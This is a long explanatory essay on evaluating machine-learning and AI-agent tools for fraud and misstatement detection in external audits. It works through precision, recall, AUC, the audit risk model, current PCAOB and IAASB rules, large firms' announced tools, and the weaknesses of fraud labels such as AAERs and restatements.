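# Machine-learning tools for fraud and risk detection in external audit: what evidence would show they are reliable

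## How an external audit works and where machine learning enters it

In an external audit, an independent firm examines a company's financial statements and publishes an opinion on them. The company's managers prepare the statements, and their pay and jobs may depend on the figures, so shareholders and lenders want somebody else to check them. Listed companies in most countries must have an audit every year. Four international networks, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, audit most of the largest ones.

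Auditors have used software to search their clients' books for decades. Many now also use machine learning to identify the companies, accounts and bookkeeping entries most likely to involve fraud or error. Machine-learning software derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. How useful its output is depends partly on the stage of the audit at which auditors use it.

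### The stages of an audit

Before examining a company's accounts, the audit firm decides whether to accept or keep the company as a client. It considers whether its own staff are independent of the company and have the skills and time for the audit, and whether the managers' record gives reason to doubt their honesty.

In the next stage, risk assessment, the auditor decides where material misstatements are likely. A material misstatement is an error or fraud in the financial statements that is large or important enough to affect readers' decisions. Suppose a pump manufacturer has $400 million in yearly sales. The auditor interviews its managers, traces how a sale is processed from order to ledger, compares this year's figures with last year's, and notices that sales rose 15% while cash from customers barely changed. The auditor therefore puts revenue at the top of the list of risks and office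 rent, which is fixed by a lease, near the bottom.

The rest of the work responds to that list. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US-listed companies, divides this work into tests of controls and substantive procedures. The board's explanation appears in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), a notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has to approve the board's rules.

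A control is a safeguard inside the company, such as a rule that no clerk may both create a supplier and pay it. The auditor picks instances from across the year and checks whether the control worked. If it did, the auditor can usually do less testing later.

Auditors use substantive procedures to look for misstatements directly. These are either analytical procedures or tests of details. In an analytical procedure, the auditor works out what a balance should be, such as rent from floor area and the rate in the lease, and compares the result with the books. In a test of details, the auditor checks individual items that make up a balance, such as invoices or entries. At the pump maker, the auditor might match sales invoices to signed delivery notes and later cash receipts. The auditor can examine every item, choose particular items with relevant characteristics, or draw a sample meant to represent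 the rest. Before machine learning, checking every item was often too much work, and auditors relied on simple filters and experience to choose particular ones.

At the end, the auditor weighs the evidence, asks the company to correct any misstatements found, and issues the opinion. A clean opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. An auditor who disagrees on one point can issue a qualified opinion, and one who thinks the accounts as a whole are wrong issues an adverse opinion. In practice, the steps of an audit don't always run in order. For example, if the team discovers a forged delivery note in the last week, it has to return to its risk assessment.

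### Reasonable assurance and materiality

A clean opinion does not guarantee that the accounts are correct. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) and adopted in many countries outside the United States, requires the auditor to obtain reasonable assurance that the statements as a whole are free from material misstatement. It defines reasonable assurance as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor reaches it by gathering enough good evidence to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving the wrong opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an "acceptably low level". Neither IFAC nor the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gives a percentage for this level, so there is no official figure to compare a tool's miss rate with.

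Audit evidence is the information an auditor gathers to support the audit opinion. According to the SEC notice, the PCAOB requires enough evidence, and requires it to be relevant to the point being tested and reliable. Reliability depends on where the information came from and on whether the company's controls over it work. Most machine-learning tools compute their scores from the company's own records, so if managers have falsified the ledger, a score computed from it rests on false data.

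Materiality is the threshold above which a misstatement is large enough to matter. Suppose the pump maker earns $40 million before tax and its auditor sets materiality at $2 million, or 5% of profit, a common starting point. One invoice overstated by $900 is immaterial, but 3,000 invoices each overstated by that amount add up to $2.7 million, which is material. A misstatement below the threshold can also be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. A tool may therefore be very good at finding wrong entries and still contribute little to the audit opinion if nearly all the entries it finds are trivial.

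### Error, fraud and why fraud is harder to find

The PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the US standard on fraud in audits, distinguishes fraud from error by intent. Recording a January sale in December is an error if the accountant did it by mistake, but fraud if the accountant did it to reach a sales target. The ledger entry may be the same in both cases. Auditors are concerned with intentional acts that materially misstate the accounts, and they do not make legal findings of fraud. These acts are either false reporting, such as inventing sales, or theft of the company's assets.

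The PCAOB also describes three conditions that are generally present when fraud occurs, none of which appears directly in a ledger: an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and a way for those involved to justify the fraud to themselves.

Fraud is harder for auditors to detect than error because the people who commit it try to hide it. They alter shipping documents, forge signatures on payments and withhold contracts, and the PCAOB acknowledges that auditors are neither trained nor expected to be experts in authenticating documents. They may also collude. Two employees can give the auditor the same false explanation for an unusual figure, and a customer involved in the scheme can confirm in writing a debt that doesn't exist. Senior managers can also override otherwise effective controls by ordering an entry that bypasses them. For these reasons, the PCAOB warns that procedures effective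 at detecting error may be ineffective against fraud, and that even a properly planned and performed audit may miss fraud.

Suppose the pump maker's sales director ships $3 million of pumps to a friendly distributor on 30 December and promises, in a private letter, to take them back in February. The invoice and delivery note are genuine, and the distributor confirms the debt. A program reading the ledger could flag the sale only by its date and size, and honest companies also make large sales in late December.

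A missing contract, an account that doesn't reconcile or an unexpected change in a ratio can each point to fraud, but the PCAOB notes that each can also have an innocent cause, such as a lost document, a clerical error or a change in economic conditions. Any method that reacts to such signs will raise false alarms, whether a person or a machine applies it.

### Classifiers, anomaly detectors, scores and thresholds

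A classifier is a model trained on labelled past cases to score how likely a new case is to be fraud or misstatement. The label is the recorded answer for each past case. A developer might assemble several thousand sets of annual accounts, each reduced to a labelled row of figures such as sales, inventory and unpaid customer bills. During training, the program adjusts the weight it gives to each figure, and to combinations of figures, until the fraud rows mostly score above the others. It then uses the same weights to score a company outside the training data.

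An anomaly detector needs no labels. It models what most items look like and scores each item by how unusual it is. Suppose the pump maker's books show 400 cash purchases of machinery in a year and one entry that adds to machinery while recording a sale. That entry gets a high score. But the score measures rarity, which is only a rough sign of wrongdoing. Buying a new factory is rare but proper, and a false entry that somebody posts every month soon looks ordinary.

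Either way, the tool gives each case a score, often between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can safely be read as an 80% chance of fraud only if somebody has checked that about 80% of the cases scoring 0.8 were fraud, and anomaly scores are seldom meant as probabilities. The auditor sets a threshold, the score at or above which the tool flags an item. The threshold often depends on the review budget, the number of flagged items the auditor will examine.

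### Precision, recall and AUC

A hypothetical ledger has 1,000 entries, of which 10 are actually fraudulent or misstated. That share, 1%, is called the base rate. An invented tool scores every entry, and the table shows the results at four thresholds.

| Flag entries scoring at least | Entries flagged | Bad entries among them | Good entries among them | Bad entries missed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
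| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.7 | 50 | 7 | 43 | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 200 | 9 | 191 | 1 | 4.5% | 90% |
| 0 (everything) | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0 | 1% | 100% |

Recall is the share of bad entries that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged entries that are bad. With the threshold at 0.7, the tool flags 50 entries for review, including 7 of the 10 bad ones, so its recall is 70% and its precision is 14%. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 catches two more bad entries, but reviewers must read another 150 entries. The right threshold depends on how serious a missed entry is compared with the value of an hour of an auditor's time.

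Accuracy, the share of all entries the tool gets right, is close to useless here. A program that never flagged anything would get 990 of 1,000 entries right, for an accuracy of 99%, but would miss all 10 that it should have flagged.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen other case. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of recall against the share of good cases flagged as the threshold falls.) The ledger contains 10 × 990 = 9,900 pairs of one bad and one good entry. Each of the four bad entries in the top band outscores the 984 good entries below that band. If good and bad entries are evenly mixed inside a band, it also beats half of the six good entries beside it, which makes 987 wins. Counting the lower bands in the same way gives

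4 × 987 + 3 × 965.5 + 2 × 873 + 1 × 399.5 = 8,990 wins,

and 8,990 / 9,900 is an AUC of 0.91. Random scores would give about 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

The tool has an AUC of 0.91, but at the 0.7 threshold, 43 out of 50 flags are wrong. AUC summarises the ranking over every possible threshold, including many that no audit team could use in practice. Most of the score comes from ranking bad entries above good ones that are so far down the list that nobody would have opened them. To know what a team will get from the tool, auditors need its precision and recall at the threshold the team will use.

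### Three uses

Some models give a whole company a single score for a given year, usually based on that year's published accounts. An audit firm can use the score before accepting a client, or while planning the audit to decide how suspicious to be. Since the accounts are public, investors and regulators can run the same kind of model. An auditor can't tell from a high score which account or invoice is wrong.

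Machine learning can also rank individual journal entries, the records in a company's books that state which accounts an amount goes to. Auditors in the United States have to test these entries for signs of fraud. According to the PCAOB, false entries often involve seldom-used accounts, come from people who don't normally make entries, appear at the end of the period with little or no explanation, or contain round numbers. Software can filter for each trait separately, but a manager who knows the filters can avoid them, for example by posting $49,730 in the middle of the month under a clerk's login. A machine learning detector scores each entry on many traits together, so a team with time to test 50 entries can start with the 50 highest scores.

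The newest use relies on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to read and write. An agent is a language model that can use files and software to carry out a task in several steps. For example, it might open a contract, extract the delivery terms, compare them with the date on which the company booked the sale, and write up the result. Agents can work on contracts, board minutes and scanned invoices, which detectors built for ledger data do not cover. When an agent answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an invoice matches an entry, precision and recall apply as they do in the table. They are harder to apply when the agent drafts a paragraph on whether the company has set aside enough for bad debts, because somebody must first decide what would count as a wrong answer.

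By 2024, auditors were using computer analysis of company data mainly to identify and assess risks, and increasingly in tests of details as well, according to PCAOB research reported in the SEC notice. They applied it mostly to revenue and money owed by customers, inventory, journal entries, expected credit losses and investments. Use varied between firms and between audits within the same firm. The research covered all data analysis, including simple recalculation, so it is better evidence of where machine learning tools would fit than of how many auditors had them.

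### What the large firms state they use in 2026

Most public information about the large firms' current tools comes from the firms themselves, and these are their own statements.

EY (2026) announced in April that it was building a system of agents into EY Canvas, the platform its staff use for audits, and that it expected the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. The firm puts the scale at 130,000 staff, 160,000 audits and more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entry data a year, an average of almost 9 million lines per audit. Precision matters at this scale because a detector that flagged one line in a thousand would still leave the average team with nearly 9,000 to examine.

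In June 2026, Deloitte launched a network of agents in its Omnia platform for nearly 85,000 staff (Deloitte, 2026). The firm says the agents' tasks include identifying possible risk factors, extracting data, analysing evidence, drafting documentation and developing preliminary conclusions for staff to review (CPA Practice Advisor, *Deloitte Unveils Connected Agentic Intelligence in Deloitte Omnia*, 2026). Developing preliminary conclusions goes well beyond flagging items for an auditor to examine.

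KPMG has for some years described a feature that scores transactions by risk and picks out outliers, and presents it as a source of "automated audit evidence". In April 2026 the firm was planning to pilot agents that direct other AI tools, starting with revenue processes and the value of physical assets, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026). In November its US firm launched a platform that places agents inside audit procedures and lets teams analyse every transaction in a population. KPMG plans to use the platform in all its private company audits from 2027, according to *KPMG launches AI-enabled audit platform in the US* (Umesh, 2026). In Britain, KPMG has also run a trial of 100 agents alongside a human audit team (Kobie, 2026, *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*).

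PwC's US firm writes in *Experience beyond numbers* that its models highlight unusual trends, anomalies and relationships, and that its staff make every judgement and sign-off. One of its executives told CFO Brew (2025) that the firm hoped to have an end-to-end AI-integrated process in place for audits of calendar year 2026. Writing for PwC Australia in *AI-native audit*, Horlin (2025) describes a pilot in which AI agents test entire data sets instead of the samples auditors traditionally draw, and promises every audit client the full system by 2028.

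These statements are decent evidence of how widely the firms intend to deploy such tools, but they provide very little evidence of how well the tools work. EY refers to "extensive and successful testing" and PwC to piloting and validating new capabilities before deployment, but neither firm gives recall, precision or the number of test cases with these claims. Deloitte's announcement has no such figures either. Testing every transaction also doesn't ensure that auditors examine the false ones, because a tool can score all 9 million lines and still rank the false ones too low for anyone to open them.

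A company buying a tool, an engagement partner (the person responsible for a particular audit and its opinion) and a regulator inspecting the finished work all lack the evidence they would need to rely on it. A high AUC is not enough, for the reasons in the table. They would need to know what work the output is going to replace, which known frauds and errors the developer tested the tool on, and how many of those it caught within the amount of review a real team could manage. They would also need evidence that it works for practising auditors on companies and years not used to develop it, and that a named person is accountable for the cases it misses.

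## Deciding what the tool's output will be used for

Suppose the pump maker's auditor runs a detector over the year's 60,000 sales invoices and it flags 50. She could ask the finance director about a few of them, decide that revenue is riskier than she had thought and plan more work on it, or pull the delivery notes and cash receipts for all 50. She could also treat the other 59,950 invoices as tested and do nothing more about them. Missing a false invoice does little harm if she only wanted some questions to ask, but it is serious if nobody is going to check the unflagged invoices.

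An audit team can't judge whether a tool is reliable enough until it has decided what the output is for. US rules also classify audit procedures by their purpose. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) updated the rules on evidence when auditors use computer analysis. It explains that a procedure's purpose, not the kind of software used, determines whether it is risk assessment, a test of controls or a substantive procedure.

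### The rules that apply in December 2026

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). Auditors of private American companies mostly follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body.

| Rule | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AS 1105 and AS 2301, as amended | Evidence; responses to risk (US-listed companies) | In force for fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 |
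| AS 2401 | Fraud (US-listed companies) | In force; the 2024 amendments left it alone |
| ISA 240 (Revised) | Fraud (international) | Takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 |
| ISA 330 and ISA 500 | Responses to risk; evidence (international) | Existing versions in force; proposed revisions open for comment until 15 December 2026 |
| AICPA practice aid on AI | AI in company reporting and in audits | Published October 2026; guidance, not a standard |

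For a company whose year ends in December, the PCAOB amendments first apply to the audit of 2026, and ISA 240 (Revised) first applies to the audit of 2027 (IAASB, 2025). The UK version of ISA 240 (Revised), the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, takes effect on the same date. The AICPA's standards board approved a new fraud standard in August (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard Clarifying Auditors' Role in Detecting Fraud*).

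Auditors are unlikely to have to follow the changes to ISA 330 and ISA 500 before 2029. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of the last quarter of 2027 for the final texts, and the board wants at least 18 months between approval and the effective date.

None of these rules was written specifically for machine learning. The PCAOB states that its amendments don't address matters specific to artificial intelligence, or how a firm decides whether a tool is fit to use. Svetlana Gadzhieva, an accountant writing for CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reports that firms assume the existing standards permit AI, but that the PCAOB has never formally confirmed this.

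The AICPA's practice aid comes closest to the subject. It has one section on companies that use AI in their reporting and one on auditors who use it in their work (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). In the second section, the AICPA asks audit teams to plan how they will use AI on each engagement, which amounts to choosing among the four uses above before the work starts. The AICPA still plans to add guidance on evaluating audit evidence when a company uses AI, and more questions and answers on auditors' own tools (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*).

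### The audit risk model

Auditors have a rough way of working out how much a test can afford to miss. They call it the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no safeguards. Control risk is the chance that the company's safeguards fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it, and it is the only one of the three that the auditor can change by doing more work.

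Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and assesses combined inherent and control risk at 50%. Detection risk can then be 5% / 50% = 10%, so if the tool is the only test, it may miss at most one material misstatement in ten. In 1,000 audits like this one, 500 companies would have materially misstated accounts. At that limit, the tool would catch 450 of them and miss 50, which is 5% of the 1,000 audits.

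That 10% has to cover misstatements missed by reviewers as well as those missed by the software. If reviewers recognise only 95% of the misstatements the tool flags, the tool has to flag 90 / 95, or nearly 95%, of all misstatements to reach 90% overall. The 10% also applies to misstatements rather than individual entries. An auditor may uncover a scheme spread over 3,000 invoices by opening one of them and following it up, and a tool that finds 99 out of 100 false entries can still miss the only large one.

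The tool can miss more misstatements if the auditor also runs a second test. Suppose the auditor writes to customers to confirm what they owe, and this test alone would miss 40% of misstatements. The tool may then miss 25%, because 40% × 25% is 10%. But the multiplication only works if the two tests fail independently, and against fraud they often won't. In the case of the friendly distributor with the private letter, the invoice looks ordinary and the distributor confirms the debt, so both tests miss the fraud. If the letters to customers miss everything the tool misses, the two tests together still miss 25% and audit risk is 12.5%, well over the target.

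The standards set no maximum miss rate for tools, and the model is a guide to reasoning rather than a measurement. Nobody has counted how many pump makers in a thousand misstate their revenue, so the 50% is a judgement. The 5% can also mislead, because it is a share of all 1,000 audits. The tool finds nothing in 550 of them, and 50 of those companies have misstated accounts, so a clean result is wrong about 9% of the time. Still, to apply the model, anyone who wants to rely on a tool has to state what share of misstatements it may miss, and then find enough known cases to show that its miss rate stays below that limit.

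### A prompt for further questions

The least demanding use is to have the tool flag things for the auditor to ask about. For example, its output might show that one sales office books most of its revenue in the last three days of each quarter. The auditor would ask why and otherwise carry out the audit as planned.

When the tool is used to suggest leads, a miss means only that the auditor doesn't get a lead she wouldn't have had without the tool. A false alarm wastes perhaps an hour and some of the client's patience. If most leads turn up nothing, the staff will stop reading them, so the figure to look at is precision, the share of leads that prove useful. A team can measure it fairly easily by recording which questions were worth asking.

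The rules mainly govern what the auditor does after asking the question. The PCAOB says that inquiry alone is not enough evidence for a conclusion about an assertion, meaning a specific claim in the accounts, such as that the recorded sales took place. If the sales manager explains that customers like to order at quarter end, the auditor has to check that against other evidence before relying on it. According to the IAASB's (2025) fact sheet, ISA 240 (Revised) also requires auditors to remain alert throughout the audit for signs of fraud they had not identified before. An auditor who gets an alarming flag therefore can't reasonably dismiss it on the grounds that the tool was only meant to suggest ideas.

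All of this assumes that the auditor takes no reassurance when the tool flags nothing. Once she worries less about revenue because the tool flagged nothing there, she is using its output to assess risk, and a missed problem does more harm.

### An input to risk assessment

Here the score affects how much work each account gets. A false alarm leads auditors to test an account that was fine, which wastes hours but leaves the opinion sound unless another account needed those hours. A miss does harm later, when the auditor cuts back tests on an account that has a problem.

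Suppose the tool gives revenue a low score, and the auditor lowers her combined assessment of inherent and control risk from 50% to 25%. Under the audit risk model, with a target audit risk of 5%, she can now accept a detection risk of 20% instead of 10%, so she tests fewer invoices. If the tool was wrong and the true figure is still 50%, her audit risk is 50% × 20% = 10%, twice what she intended. A tool that can only raise the assessed risk doesn't create this problem, so it seems reasonable to ask for much less evidence before using a tool to add work than before using it to reduce work.

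Current rules also limit the harm. Under AS 2301, the auditor must perform substantive procedures for each relevant assertion of every significant account, whatever the control risk. ISA 330 has a similar requirement for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from the Australian standard-setter, explains that the IAASB now proposes to remove the ISA 330 requirement. The IAASB reasons that auditors assess risk more rigorously than they used to, and it would add stronger documentation expectations and a final check on whether the evidence is sufficient.

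I think the proposal is defensible for audits in general, but it would raise the stakes for scoring tools.

The floor means that somebody tests every material account, even one that a tool has wrongly scored as safe and that might otherwise go untested.

ISA 240 (Revised) will require the auditor to evaluate, before finishing the audit, whether the earlier assessments of fraud risk still look right. The team will therefore have to check any low score the tool gave at the planning stage against what it has found since.

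### A way of selecting items to test

In this use, the tool selects which invoices or journal entries a person will examine. Under AS 2401, auditors use their judgment to choose which journal entries to test for fraud, so the tool's ranking can guide that choice.

For each false alarm, an auditor spends time checking a good entry. In the earlier table, 43 of the 50 flagged entries were good, so checking them at half an hour each would take 21.5 hours. If auditors can review only a fixed number of entries, each false alarm may also displace a bad entry further down the list. When the tool misses a bad entry, nobody examines it unless another test happens to select it.

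The amended AS 2301 covers both the items a tool flags and those it doesn't. The auditor has to determine whether the flagged items, individually or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. The PCAOB acknowledges that software may return dozens or even hundreds of items, and it doesn't require a separate investigation of each. For example, if invoices and payments differ only because exchange rates moved, and the contracts allow for that, the auditor may be able to address the differences as a group. Unrelated items may need separate work.

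The auditor has to decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material misstatement. If there is, she has to test them too. Suppose the 50 flagged invoices come to $30 million of the pump maker's $400 million in sales. With materiality at $2 million, a misstatement of little more than half a percent in the other $370 million would be material. If she finds nothing wrong with the 50, she learns very little about the other sales, because the tool picked the 50 for being unusual, so they aren't representative.

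The auditor therefore needs either good evidence of the tool's recall or direct testing of the invoices it didn't flag, such as a random sample of them. If she tests a sample, the tool only has to select invoices better than the filters and hunches it replaces, which is much easier to show than a miss rate below 10%.

The PCAOB reports cases in which auditors broke its rules when evaluating items that computer analysis had identified. According to CalCPA, inspectors have criticised firms in recent reports for using AI to find unusual journal entries without recording how they calibrated it or evaluated the false positives.

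### A replacement for a test

The most demanding use is to replace some of the auditor's work with the tool's result. A miss then goes straight through to the opinion, and the 10% in the worked example applies in full. False alarms also become more dangerous. A tool that flags 1% of 60,000 invoices produces 600 items to investigate, and a team facing a deadline will be tempted to raise the threshold or clear the items in bulk. Either choice adds misses that didn't appear in the developer's tests.

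Whether the rules allow the substitution depends on the risk. For a significant risk, which includes any fraud risk, the PCAOB requires tests of details, so analytical procedures alone are not enough. Its amendments require the auditor to choose procedures that suit the objective, such as checking a transaction's date, amount or contractual terms, and apply them to every item selected.

A program that matches each invoice to a shipping record and a cash receipt fits that description fairly well. An anomaly score does not fit it well, because it measures how rare an entry is, while the auditor needs to know whether the sale took place. The PCAOB's release doesn't settle whether anomaly scores qualify, but it is hard to see how a low score could count as a test of a particular sale.

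The international rules are similar for now. When an auditor responds to a significant risk with substantive procedures only, ISA 330 requires those procedures to include tests of details, and the proposed revision keeps this requirement. However, the AUASB notes that the revision would change the definition of substantive procedures from ones that "comprise" tests of details and substantive analytical procedures to ones that "include" them. The IAASB made this small change to leave room for new techniques, and it could matter later.

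One run of the software can serve as both risk assessment and a substantive procedure. The IAASB's *Audit Evidence* (2019) recorded uncertainty over whether a single data analysis could be both. The amended AS 1105 allows it, provided that the auditor achieves each objective. In the PCAOB's example, an analysis of purchasing shows how much the company paid to new suppliers, which helps to assess risk. It also matches every payment to an approved order and an invoice, which is a test of details. If the matching is inadequate, the auditor has to do other substantive work, however useful the information about new suppliers was.

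Audit teams can easily break the same rule over time. For example, a firm approves a tool for risk assessment, the tool finds nothing for two years, and in the third year a team drops a test because of it. The team is now using the tool as a substitute for that test, based on evidence gathered for a different purpose.

### The records the tool reads

The PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group has worried that auditors who use computer analysis may rely too heavily on information supplied by the company. Much of that information came from outside, as customer orders or bank statements, but was then stored in the company's systems, where someone could have altered it.

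Paragraph .10A of the amended AS 1105 requires the auditor to find out where the company got the information and what the company did with it. She then has to test the information for changes or test the company's controls over receiving, keeping and processing it. For instance, she might compare the orders in the company's system with the ones customers sent. A change from European to American date format would probably do no harm, but altered quantities or deleted customer details would make the data unreliable.

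In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for US audit firms, argued that paragraph .10A was not clear enough to implement and asked the PCAOB to defer its effective date (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The board responded in September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) and kept the effective date.

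The PCAOB expects auditors to put more effort into checking information they use in a substantive procedure or a test of controls than information they use in risk assessment. An auditor who wants to replace a test with the tool therefore needs stronger evidence about both the tool and the ledger than one who uses the tool only to assess risk.

The proposed ISA 500 would change auditors' duty from considering the relevance and reliability of information to evaluating them. The AUASB lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as the attributes they would weigh. Authenticity is hard to assess with a detector that reads only ledger data, because a forged invoice and a genuine one can produce identical rows.

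### Reading every entry or drawing a sample

Audit firms often present the analysis of every transaction as an advance on sampling. It does remove sampling risk, the risk that a sample misses a problem because it happens not to include the bad items. If 600 of the pump maker's 60,000 invoices are false, a random sample of 60 has about a 55% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance. But if the only false invoice is a very large one, even the sample of 300 has a 99.5% chance of missing it. A program that reads all 60,000 will at least read that invoice.

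A program can read every invoice and still not recognise the false ones. Suppose the staff who invented the 600 invoices also entered 600 matching shipments. A program that compares quantities invoiced with quantities shipped will pass them all. An auditor who draws 300 invoices, half a percent of the population, will get about three of the false ones. If she asks the carriers and customers for their own documents, she has a fair chance of noticing that no carrier ever collected the pumps.

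Neither method finds what the company left out of its books. A tool can analyze the whole ledger and still miss a supplier's bill that the company hid and never recorded.

Some commenters on the PCAOB's proposal asked whether it is enough evidence when a tool is run on an entire population and flags nothing. The PCAOB declined to name any situation in which it would be, because circumstances vary too much. In its example, which compares quantities invoiced with quantities shipped, the auditor may still need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as purchase orders and cash receipts.

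## Collecting cases known to be fraud or error

To measure a tool's recall, the tester has to know which of the invoices, entries or companies it scored actually involved fraud or error. The tester compares the tool's flags with a list of labels, so mistakes in the list distort the result. If nobody has discovered a company's fraud, flagging that company counts as a false alarm and passing it counts as a correct answer. A tool that reproduces the list's mistakes can therefore score better than a tool that makes no mistakes.

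Labels for audit tools come mainly from these sources:

| Source | What it captures | What it misses | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAERs | Serious alleged misreporting that the SEC pursued | Undetected fraud, and detected fraud the SEC left alone | About five years after the fraud, on average |
| Restatements | Errors and frauds that companies corrected in published accounts | Frauds that never led to a correction | Months or years after the accounts |
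| Penalties outside the US | Breaches that a national regulator punished | Whatever that regulator lacks the staff or powers to pursue | Often years |
| Auditors' own adjustments | Mostly errors, found during an audit | Everything the auditor overlooked | Before the audit ends |
| Anomalies planted in real ledgers | The kinds of false entry a tester thought of | Every other kind | At once |
| Wholly synthetic data | The same, among simulated honest records | Every other kind, and the untidiness of real books | At once |

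### AAERs, restatements and lawsuits

The SEC publishes an Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release (AAER) when it acts against a company, an auditor or an executive over alleged accounting or auditing misconduct. *AAER Dataset Description*, the guide to a collection that many researchers use, counts 4,278 releases between 1982 and 2021. These include only 1,087 cases that affected a company's quarterly or annual accounts, or about 27 a year for the whole US stock market.

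An AAER is fairly good evidence that something serious went wrong, although companies usually settle without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations. The lack of an AAER is much weaker evidence that the accounts were honest. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, points out that no AAER is directed at Enron itself, even though its chief executive and finance chief went to prison.

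A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements are far more common than AAERs, but most have nothing to do with fraud. *Measuring Accounting Fraud and Irregularities Using Public and Private Enforcement*, by Yust and co-authors, reports that many restatements lack any credible allegation of fraud, including some that a widely used database marks as fraudulent. Many companies that faced credible allegations never restated. The paper recommends combining SEC cases that allege fraud with shareholder lawsuits that courts did not dismiss. A list built only from SEC cases would leave out Lehman Brothers, whose "Repo 105" transactions led to a lawsuit.

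The choice of label can change the apparent base rate fivefold. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) reports that in an average year between 1998 and 2005, 2.6% of large US companies were misreporting in ways that led to an SEC enforcement release (AAER), 3.4% in ways that led to a securities lawsuit, and 13.5% in ways that led to a restatement for more than a clerical error. A tool's reported precision is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer names the label.

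*Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, 2017) compares four databases of AAERs, restatements and lawsuits with detailed histories of 1,243 cases that US authorities had punished. Depending on the database, 13% to 61% of the events it should have contained were missing or unusable, and only 2.6% to 42.6% of its events involved fraud. Only 39% of the statistical results held up when one database replaced another.

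The databases also recorded cases late, on average between 109 and 1,008 days after the public first learned of them. AAERs take even longer when measured from the fraud itself. Gow cites an average gap of five years, a figure from an early version of a paper by Bao and colleagues whose results are now disputed. At that pace, the average fraud in the 2026 accounts would get its AAER in 2031, and until then a tester would count the company as honest.

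### Foreign penalties and audit files

Outside the United States, testers often have to use penalties from national regulators. China's securities regulator and stock exchanges, for example, publish sanctions against listed companies, and many Chinese fraud models use them as labels. A penalty may be for late disclosure or insider dealing, so testers have to read the notices and pick out the ones about false accounts. An audit firm that pools penalties from several countries also mixes different definitions of misconduct, and a country with a weak regulator will appear to have less fraud than it does.

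A large audit firm's files, which outsiders can't see, contain a great many adjustments (corrections its auditors asked for), most of them to errors only months old. The files also show which items an auditor examined and found correct. Enforcement records don't show this, so in a dataset built from them, every company the regulator never looked at counts as honest.

Audit files contain few frauds, and auditors find misstatements only where they look. If a firm has always concentrated on large December invoices, most of the errors in its files will be in those invoices, and a tool trained on the files will direct the next team to the same kind of invoice. An adjustment may also correct a total, such as cutting inventory by $1.2 million, without identifying the entries that were wrong.

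### How much fraud nobody finds

Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies when the Enron scandal broke in late 2001. These companies all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds, as did journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls).

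The researchers counted how many frauds that began before December 2001 had been discovered by the end of 2003, both at former Andersen clients and at other companies. Dividing the rate of discovered fraud at the other companies by the rate at the former Andersen clients gives the share of frauds that normal scrutiny catches, provided that the two groups were equally likely to commit fraud and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients.

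The published totals imply that auditors exposed 7 frauds among 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%) and 14 among 2,404 other companies (0.58%). Dividing 0.58 by 1.98 gives a detection rate of 29%. The rate for restatements was 34%. The researchers' best estimate, which pools these two measures, is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. The rate for AAERs was 52%, which they regard as too high because the SEC had little reason to bring cases against an audit firm that no longer existed. They infer from the 33% that about 10% of large US listed companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, with an interval of 7% to 14%.

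Some frauds probably escaped the extra scrutiny, in which case the true detection rate is below a third. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, the true rate is higher. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that they were. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients looked no worse on any of eight measures, and between 2004 and 2006 they did not have significantly more newly exposed frauds. The estimate's age is a larger problem for anyone using it in 2026, because every fraud in it began before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on auditing and company controls.

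The estimate has also changed over time. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the share of fraud detected at one quarter and the share of large companies committing fraud at one in seven. Other researchers' estimates, collected in the 2023 paper, vary more widely. Two statistical models put the share of companies committing fraud at 10% to 15%, and a survey of finance chiefs put it at 18%. Another model, which uses a looser definition that includes any manipulation of the accounts, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate them and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. One third is a reasonable detection rate for worked examples, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a constant.

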